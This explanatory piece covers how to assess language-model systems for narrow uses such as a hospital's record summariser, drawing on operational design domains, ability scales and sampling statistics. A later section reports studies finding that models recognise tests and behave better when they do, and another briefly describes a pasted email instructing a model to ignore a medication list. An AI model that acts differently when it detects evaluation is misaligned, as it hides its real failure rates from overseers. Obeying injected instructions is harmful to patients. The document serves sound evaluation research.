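OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's agents perform on its own research work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code that serves models to users.

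Suppose a team gives the agents only these two kinds of work and the same success rates apply. The agents would succeed at 74% of tasks if nine in ten were monitoring, but at only 30% if nine in ten were writing code, compared with the overall figure of 46%.

Success at a hard task is much weaker evidence of success at an easier one for language models than for people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad when they still couldn't reliably tell the time. It also cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used mathematics tests, from 2% of one test to 42% of another, so even average scores on these tests may be wrong.

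### An ODD for a general-purpose system

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable task, and that assessors should not start by trying. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle. Khlaaf therefore extends the operational design domain (ODD) from driving to AI systems in general, and asks for a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

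The proposed ODD has five categories: the application, the people involved, the "vector" (the data, software or interface through which harm could arise), legally protected characteristics such as race and age, and the assets at risk. Assessors go through combinations of these and list the hazards. They rate each hazard by severity and probability, choose measures to reduce it, and rate it again. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the application is health, the vector is training data and the characteristic is race. The hazard is that a skin-cancer classifier trained on too few images of darker skin misses cancers.

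Here is an invented specification for a hospital tool that uses a language model to summarise patient records:

| Category | What the hospital permits | How it enforces or checks this |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Discharge summaries on general wards, with no new diagnoses or advice on doses | One button starts a summary, and users can't type requests |
| People | Doctors who are treating the patient, and who read and sign every summary | Login and signature |
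| Vector | Typed English notes and laboratory reports, up to 40,000 words in total, and one fixed version of the model and its instructions | Software checks before each run |
| Protected characteristics | Adults of any age, sex or ethnic origin | Separate error rates for each group |
| Assets | Read-only access to one patient's record | Access rights |

One hazard is a summary that omits a severe allergy. Suppose the hospital accepts this for at most 1 in 1,000 patients who have one. By the rule for tests without failures, showing with 95% confidence that the model meets this limit requires summaries of 2,995 such patients' records, none of which omits the allergy. The doctor's signature adds some protection, but the hospital would have to measure how often doctors notice an omission before relying on it.

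Khlaaf's categories are closer to a checklist for finding hazards than to the parameters and ranges of an aviation ODD. The hospital itself had to supply all the limits in the table. Khlaaf also does not specify how to estimate the probability of each hazard, so the framework identifies what to test but gives no error rates. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* similarly applies the ODD to systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk.

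### Whether anyone can bound language

A more basic objection is that language has no natural parameters to put limits on. Engineers can measure fog in metres of visibility, and more fog generally makes a sign harder to see. The length and language of a text reveal little about its meaning. Two records can match on every parameter in the table and differ by only a few words, yet need opposite summaries because one lists a penicillin allergy and the other notes that tests have ruled it out. Text can also contain instructions. If somebody pastes into the notes an email asking the reader to ignore the medication list, the model might do so.

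The objection is correct about the text itself, but much of it also applies to camera images. An aviation ODD addresses it by limiting the circumstances in which the camera takes pictures. A hospital can similarly limit who writes the notes, on which wards and in which software, and then test a sample of the records produced under those limits.

The deployer of a public chatbot can't control what people type into it. The deployer can exclude a subject such as medical advice, but needs another model to recognise the subject, and that model also makes mistakes. If it recognises 95% of medical questions and users ask a million of them a day, it misses 50,000 a day. For an agent, limiting actions is more useful than limiting words. For example, a hospital can't list every sentence its agent might encounter, but it can make sure the agent has no means of changing a prescription.

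### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) aims to predict how a model will do on tasks it hasn't been tested on. The paper uses the same scales to describe the abilities each task demands and the abilities each model has.

The 18 scales run from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person. A separate score gives the percentage chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75 for a question with four options. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using written descriptions and three examples for each level. Five people rated a sample of the questions and agreed on joint ratings, which had an average rank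 correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's.

To measure one ability, the researchers take the questions at each level of that scale and discard those with a higher demand on any other scale. They calculate the share that the model gets right at each level and fit a falling curve, in essence

$$\Pr(\text{success at level } l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{a(l-\theta)}}$$

Here $a$ is the steepness of the curve, and the ability $\theta$ is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and an average score of 62% on the questions used. Repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times would reduce that average to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. The ability therefore depends much less than an average does on which questions the testers chose.

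An ability of 4.3 does not mean that the model is safe to use on all tasks up to that level. Its adequacy can depend as much on the steepness of the curve, $a$, as on its ability. If $a$ were 1 (an invented value), the model would succeed 79% of the time at level 3 and 98.7% of the time at level 0, so it would not meet a 99% requirement at any level on the scale. If $a$ were 2, it would meet the requirement on tasks up to level 2.

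### How well the profiles predict success

For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor that uses a question's ratings to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly. They compared it with two predictors that use the question's text. The table gives the AUC for separating the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

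| Predictor uses | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, with a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Question text, with averaged word representations | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings have little advantage on familiar tasks but a larger one on unfamiliar tasks, which matter more to a deployer. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, named after the method, describes the result as about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This figure is probably GPT-4o's AUC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which doesn't mean that 88% of predictions are right.

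On new benchmarks, the AUC was 0.83 for GPT-4o but 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study. The researchers say this is partly because the collection has too few questions hard enough to make the best models fail. Today's models are far stronger than o1, so the scales need harder questions before they can show where these models fail.

On new benchmarks, the predicted probabilities were off by about 4 percentage points on average. This is accurate enough to choose between two models, but a hospital that allows one omission in 1,000 can't rely on it. The hospital could still use the ratings to decide what to test. For example, if its longest records place higher demands on the model than the rest, it should test more of them.

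### Work that builds on the scales

*Scales++* (2025) uses the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions, and *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) links their levels to the estimated share of the world's population that would succeed.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, apply a similar method to jobs. They argue that a weaker system with predictable failures can be easier to deploy than a stronger one with unpredictable failures, because people can plan for the failures. They estimated profiles for six AI systems and asked 410 employees which abilities their work requires. If $\theta_k$ is a system's ability and $w_k$ the importance of that ability for a task, with the weights adding up to 1, the suitability score is

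$$S = \prod_k \theta_k^{\,w_k}$$

If two abilities are equally important, a system with values of 16 and 1 gets the same score, 4, as a system with values of 4 and 4, even though the first may be useless for a task that needs both abilities. A more general form of the formula gives low abilities more influence, which seems better where one weakness can cause harm. Prunty and colleagues present the score as a way to find candidates for a pilot, since it compares systems but does not give a probability of success.

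A model can also fail because of a tendency rather than a lack of ability. A summariser that is too cautious leaves out uncertain findings, and one that is too bold presents guesses as facts. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each task a range of suitable values for a tendency, from $b_l$ to $b_u$:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma(a(\theta-b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u-\theta)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

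In this formula, $\theta$ is the strength of the model's tendency, and $A$ scales the curve so that it peaks at 1 in the middle of the range, with success less likely on either side. Adding tendencies to the ability ratings raised the AUC by 0.019 on unseen benchmarks but made no significant difference on familiar ones. The tasks were mostly exam-style questions, and the researchers expect tendencies to matter more for agents on long tasks.

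### Models that recognise tests

Testing assumes that a model behaves in use as it does on similar inputs in a test. This may not hold for language models, because they can often tell a test from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) asked models to separate test transcripts from real ones. The best model had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

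Recognising a test matters if it changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model in September 2025, states that the model recognised many alignment tests as tests and generally behaved unusually well after saying so. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found causal evidence of the same effect in OpenAI models, which took fewer covert actions when their reasoning showed awareness of a test.

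Suppose a model recognises a share $q$ of test cases. If it fails at a rate $r_1$ when it recognises a test and $r_0$ when it doesn't, the test measures

$$r = q\,r_1 + (1-q)\,r_0$$

Suppose a model has a measured failure rate $r$ of 1% and never fails on the cases it recognises as tests. If the share it recognises, $q$, is 80%, then its failure rate on the other cases, $r_0$, is 5%. If $q$ is 98%, $r_0$ is 50%. The failure rate in use could be close to $r_0$, because there is no test to recognise. A larger test only gives a more precise estimate of $r$. Testers also don't know $q$, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

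A model that changes its behaviour when it detects signs of a test resembles one that uses the hospital's metal token as a shortcut. Researchers can look for internal features linked to test recognition, for instance with sparse autoencoders, and suppress them to see whether behaviour changes. If nothing changes, they may have missed some of the features. If behaviour gets worse, the suppression may have damaged something else.

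A narrow deployment offers a simpler solution. The hospital can run its summariser on each day's real records without showing the results to the treating doctors, and have other doctors check them. The inputs are then the same as in use, so they contain no signs of a test. This is much harder for an agent that can delete files or send payments, because testers have to replace the real systems with imitations, which may contain signs of a test.

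### Which methods carry over to a narrow deployment

Sampling carries over best. The hospital can draw records at random, count errors and calculate a confidence interval without knowing anything about the inside of the model. One difference is that many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same record can produce a good summary today and a bad one tomorrow. The failure probability becomes

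$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_x \Pr(x)\,\rho(x)$$

where $\rho(x)$ is the share of runs on record $x$ that fail. To estimate this average, one run on each of 3,000 records is better than 30 runs on each of 100, because it covers more of the variation between patients. Repeated runs are useful for investigating a particular record, because a single run can easily miss an omission that happens only occasionally.

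Slices and behavioural tests also work well. Testers can change a patient's name and check that the medical content of the summary stays the same, or add an allergy and check that it appears. Combinatorial testing can cover combinations of ward, document type and length, but not the meanings of the documents. A monitor can enforce the limits in the specification, and ordinary software can check that every drug in the summary appears in the record.

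Methods that depend on the model's internals or training data are much harder to use. Current proof tools work only on far smaller networks, and nobody has formally defined what makes a summary faithful, so that property can't be proved. Engineers can still prove properties of the conventional software around the model, for example that the system has no write access to prescriptions. The hospital usually can't see the training data, which limits any detector that compares inputs with that data. It also means the hospital can't complete the data and learning stages of an AMLAS safety case, so it has to rely on the developer's documents for those stages and give more weight to its own verification.

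The hospital also doesn't control when the model changes. A supplier may replace the model without changing the product name, and an ability profile or a clean run of 2,995 records then describes a model no longer in use. The contract should therefore let the hospital keep a fixed version until it has tested the next one. If the supplier withdraws the old version before then, the hospital has to go back to writing summaries by hand.
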